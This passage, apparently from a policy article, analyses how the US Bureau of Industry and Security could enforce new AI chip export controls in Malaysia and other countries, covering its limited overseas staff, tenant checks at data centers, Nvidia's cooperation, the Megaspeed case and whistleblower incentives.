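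BIS has traditionally had very few staff abroad, with only about a dozen export control officers posted overseas in the years before the rule. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, reported that one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In the early 2020s, BIS carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, covering every kind of controlled goods, from aircraft parts to chemicals. Congress has since given the agency more money, so it may now have more officers.

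Checking the tenants of Malaysia's data centers would be harder than visiting the buildings. Malaysia has 55 data centers in operation, and one officer visiting one a week, with Malaysia's permission, could see them all in just over a year. But an end-use check mainly confirms that the hardware is where it should be. To check the tenants, the officer would need contracts, payment records and perhaps network data, along with someone who could trace the tenants' owners.

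Critics also doubt that new rules are the best use of BIS's existing staff. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for not publishing evidence for each of the five countries or explaining how it will measure success. BIS must now also process applications for most advanced chips going to those countries. If it takes staff from investigations to do this, the rule could make some kinds of cheating harder to catch.

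Large clusters are difficult to hide. The cheapest way to exceed the threshold with new Nvidia hardware costs about $10 million, and a leading Chinese developer would want a far larger cluster. Clusters on the scale of ByteDance's planned rental need thousands of servers and tens of megawatts of electricity. Journalists traced several of these deals through customs records, company registers and people in the industry, without any power to demand documents. BIS can demand documents from American suppliers, and the new licence requirement should give it a record of most new chips going to non-US operators in the five countries.

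If BIS can persuade Nvidia, the dominant chip supplier, to stop supplying suspicious operators, it does not need to send an officer to every operator. Nvidia has assets and staff in the United States, so a US penalty could hurt it much more than it could hurt a company in Johor. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the US government blacklisted Megaspeed.

But that record is mixed. Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records, by which time Megaspeed had probably bought billions of dollars of hardware. Nvidia also earns money from every sale, and many operators buy through server makers such as Aivres. Its cooperation would be less useful against an operator that buys servers second-hand or uses another manufacturer's chips.

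Employees may be as useful as inspectors for detecting violations. An engineer who handles a tenant's support requests can know who the tenant really is, even if the contract says otherwise. In May 2025, the Justice Department extended its awards for corporate whistleblowers to sanctions offences and trade fraud, but it is unclear how often a report of an unlicensed rental would qualify.

BIS can probably find most of the very large rentals if it makes them a priority. It is much less likely to find a tenant renting 1,000 chips through a convincing shell company. Even though Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, the US government took about two years to blacklist it after opening an investigation.
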